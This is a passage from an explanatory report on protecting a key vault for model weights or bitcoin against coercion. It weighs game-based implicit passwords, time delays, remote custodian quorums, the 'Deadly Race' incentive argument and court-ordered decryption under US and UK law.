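The secret has about 38 bits of entropy, far fewer than the 256 bits of an encryption key, but an attacker would have to play the game in person to test each guess. In experiments, people recruited online kept their advantage over time and couldn't reliably recognise even short pieces of their sequence.

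The method protects against an attacker who wants to extract a password and use it elsewhere, but not against one who brings the victim to the terminal and forces them to play the game. Bojinov and colleagues assumed that guards or other controls at the terminal would prevent this. A vault with a fingerprint reader already requires the custodian to come in person, so the game would add several minutes to each opening but little protection against coercion.

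### Delays

A time delay keeps the vault from releasing the key until hours or days after a request is approved. Banks have used time locks for more than a century, often posting signs to warn robbers that the staff can't open the safe.

Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which a delay stopped a theft. The attackers had forced victims to start a transfer, but the exchanges held transfers for 24 hours, which gave the victims time to cancel. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a delay can stop a real attack.

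A delay has to last longer than the attackers can hold their victims. The men near Le Mans stayed for 40 minutes. Xakep reports that two attackers in Alès, in the south of France, held a couple for more than two hours. Police came because neighbours had heard the screams, and the attackers fled. A 24-hour delay would have outlasted both attacks. But the kidnappers in Malaysia held their victim for four days, so even 72 hours wouldn't always be enough.

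The extra time is useful only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Suppose a colleague or relative has a 50% chance of noticing in each 12-hour period:

chance that somebody notices = 1 − 0.5^(hours ÷ 12)

A 24-hour delay gives a 75% chance that someone will notice the custodian's kidnapping before the vault opens, and a 72-hour delay gives just over 98%. A kidnapper can lower these chances by making the custodian reply to messages. Daily video calls with an agreed code word would raise them.

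An attacker can also avoid the delay by waiting for a routine opening. If the custodians have already requested the key for Friday morning, a gang can take a custodian's family hostage on Thursday night. The owner should keep the schedule secret and let any custodian postpone an opening without giving a reason. *Boomerang* goes further by making the date unpredictable. Each of its five devices generates a secret random number of steps, and the withdrawal goes ahead only after every device has completed its steps, which could take months. The custodians don't know when that will be, so they can't tell an attacker.

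Delays work well for archived weights. For a running service, the owner can instead delay changes to the release policy, so that machines already on the approved list still get their keys immediately.

### Custodians out of reach

If opening the vault requires a quorum of custodians, forcing one of them isn't enough. CertiK recommends spreading approvals across people in different places, and *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3 (2026)* gives similar advice about keys. The reasoning doesn't depend on figures from CertiK, which sells security advice.

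An attacker who needs three custodians has to control three households at the same time. If a gang had a 60% chance of taking over one household without anyone raising the alarm, its chance with three would be 0.6³, or about 22%. With five men per household, as near Le Mans, it would also need 15 people, any of whom might talk or make a mistake. The Northern Bank robbery shows that an organised gang can control two households at once.

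The custodians' location matters as much as their number. If all three have to meet at the vault, an attacker can wait until they arrive, or find them at the same hotel the night before. They are safer approving from separate guarded offices in different cities. Putting the offices in different countries also forces a gang to operate in places where it may have no contacts. But each office needs its own reader and a secure connection to the vault, which gives a remote intruder more to attack.

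Ordekian and colleagues note that requiring several signatures gives victims a believable reason for being unable to pay. This can prevent violence only if the attacker knows about the requirement in advance, so the owner should publish the rule but keep the custodians' names secret.

Custodians who are far away can still be pressured by a threat to kill a colleague, as Balland's associates were. The owner can reduce this pressure by taking the decision away from them. If a custodian goes missing, any two colleagues could trigger a 30-day freeze, enforced by the hardware, that no one can shorten. The kidnappers would then gain nothing by sending threats, provided they knew about the freeze and believed it was real. The drawback is that a dishonest pair could use the freeze to shut the vault for a month.

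A quorum is also the best of these defences against blackmail. Delays don't help much if the victim is too ashamed or frightened to tell anyone, but a second custodian who isn't being blackmailed can still refuse. The company can make reporting easier by promising not to fire anyone over what the blackmailer threatens to reveal, unless it is a serious crime.

### The "Deadly Race"

Some protections might put the victim in more danger. *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody* (user1, 2026) summarises the argument of the same author's preprint, *The Deadly Race*, which has not been peer reviewed. The argument starts from the fact that people can prove they know a key by using it, but can't prove they have forgotten one or kept no backup.

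Suppose a robber takes a device that will eventually give up its bitcoin but only after some weeks. If the robber lets the owner go, the owner may use a backup to move the money first. The owner can promise not to, or swear that there is no backup, but can't prove it. The robber therefore has a financial reason to keep the owner captive or kill them. In symbols, the robber's expected gain is:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × V − C

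P₀ is the robber's chance of getting the money if the victim goes free, P₁ is the chance if the victim doesn't, V is the value at stake, and C is the added downside for the robber, such as a longer prison sentence. If killing the victim raised the chance from 20% to 70% and the wallet held €10 million, the robber's expected gain would be €5 million before subtracting C.

The preprint concludes that a design should leave the attacker either no workable route to the asset or one that ends the attack at once. A slower route is more dangerous. This counts against PINs that wipe a device, because the makers also tell customers to keep a recovery backup. The wipe removes the easy route to the money, but the backup gives the attacker a reason to keep hurting the owner. Rubberhose, an older encryption system co-developed by Julian Assange, had a related problem because it used different keys to open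 different parts of a disk. An interrogator would have no clear reason to stop, since nobody could prove they had given up every key (Willison, 2010).

Quorums do well by this standard if the other custodians are out of the attacker's reach. A single captive can't open the vault or win a race against the attacker, so P₁ and P₀ are both close to zero and the attacker gains nothing by killing the captive. user1 likewise says a co-signer must be remote, because an attacker could also capture one in the same house.

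Whether a delay works depends on who can cancel the request. If the coerced custodian is the only person who knows the request is illegitimate, the attacker has a strong reason to hold them for the full 72 hours. If the request lapses unless two distant custodians confirm it, keeping the victim quiet isn't enough. Requiring confirmation is safer than relying on objections, because a request that nobody responds to lapses instead of going through.

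Zeroisation, in which an HSM erases its key on a duress signal, may not end the coercion, because a sensible owner has a backup and the attacker will expect one. This is another reason to protect the backup with a quorum and a delay, and the owner should say publicly that both are in place.

The race matters less for weights than for bitcoin. An owner who moves bitcoin leaves the thief with nothing, but a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights keeps that copy whatever the owner does. The released custodian can still raise the alarm, so the company can replace key shares and guard the remaining custodians. An attacker who has only some of the shares would therefore still have a reason to keep the custodian captive.

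The evidence that robbers reason this way is thin. The preprint's 352 coded incidents come from a public list, and its author calls the figures directional and warns that they depend on press coverage. Murder was the main act in six of Ordekian and colleagues' 105 cases, and CertiK recorded one murder among the 52 attacks in the first half of 2026. Hired attackers may not understand a wallet's design, and many run when the police come. But a vault's owner can easily avoid a slow route that depends on the victim's silence, so the precaution is worth taking even if the theory is only partly right.

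### Forced by a court

Police may try to open a device by putting a suspect's finger on it. In the United States, whether this is legal depends partly on the Fifth Amendment, which says people can't be forced to testify against themselves. Courts have long allowed police to take fingerprints and blood samples, because these don't reveal what a person is thinking. Unlocking a device is a harder case, because it may show that the person controls the device and knows how to open it.

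Two federal appeals courts have reached different results on whether officers can make a suspect unlock a phone with his thumb. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that officers could use a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone. It reasoned that this required no mental effort from him and resembled a blood test, but it limited the ruling to the facts of the case. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that FBI agents had violated a suspect's rights by ordering him to unlock his phone with his thumb, because doing so revealed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it. One difference is that the officers in *Payne* put the parolee's thumb on the phone themselves, while the agents in *Brown* ordered the suspect to do it.

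Courts haven't settled on a consistent rule for passwords either. The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed orders requiring people to enter or disclose a password, while those of Indiana and Pennsylvania have ruled against such orders. A developer with staff in several states can't assume that the same rule applies to all of them.

These cases concern suspects and their own devices, so they offer a custodian less protection than they seem to. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records can't use that privilege to refuse a subpoena for them, even if handing them over would incriminate that person. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a custodian of weights.

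In the United Kingdom, the authorities can serve a notice under section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requiring the recipient to decrypt data or, in some circumstances, hand over the key. Refusing can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. If the recipient claims no longer to have the key and produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution has to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt, a protection that a robber's victim doesn't have. When several people in a company have the key, the notice normally goes to a senior officer.

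An order to the company gets round most of the defences in this section. The company can tell its custodians to assemble, wait out the delay and open the vault, all within the quorum's rules. Putting custodians abroad may slow this down, but a court can still punish the part of the company in its jurisdiction. In the 1980s, American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands. A custodian in another country might refuse because local law forbids the release, which leaves the company facing conflicting demands from two governments.

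The owner also needs a way to recognise a false order. Ordekian and colleagues found kidnappers who posed as police, and five cases in which corrupt officers took victims to police stations and extorted cryptocurrency from them. Custodians should pass any order to the company's lawyers, who can call the court on a number they looked up themselves. The custodians should open the vault only after the lawyers confirm the order, and release no more than it requires.
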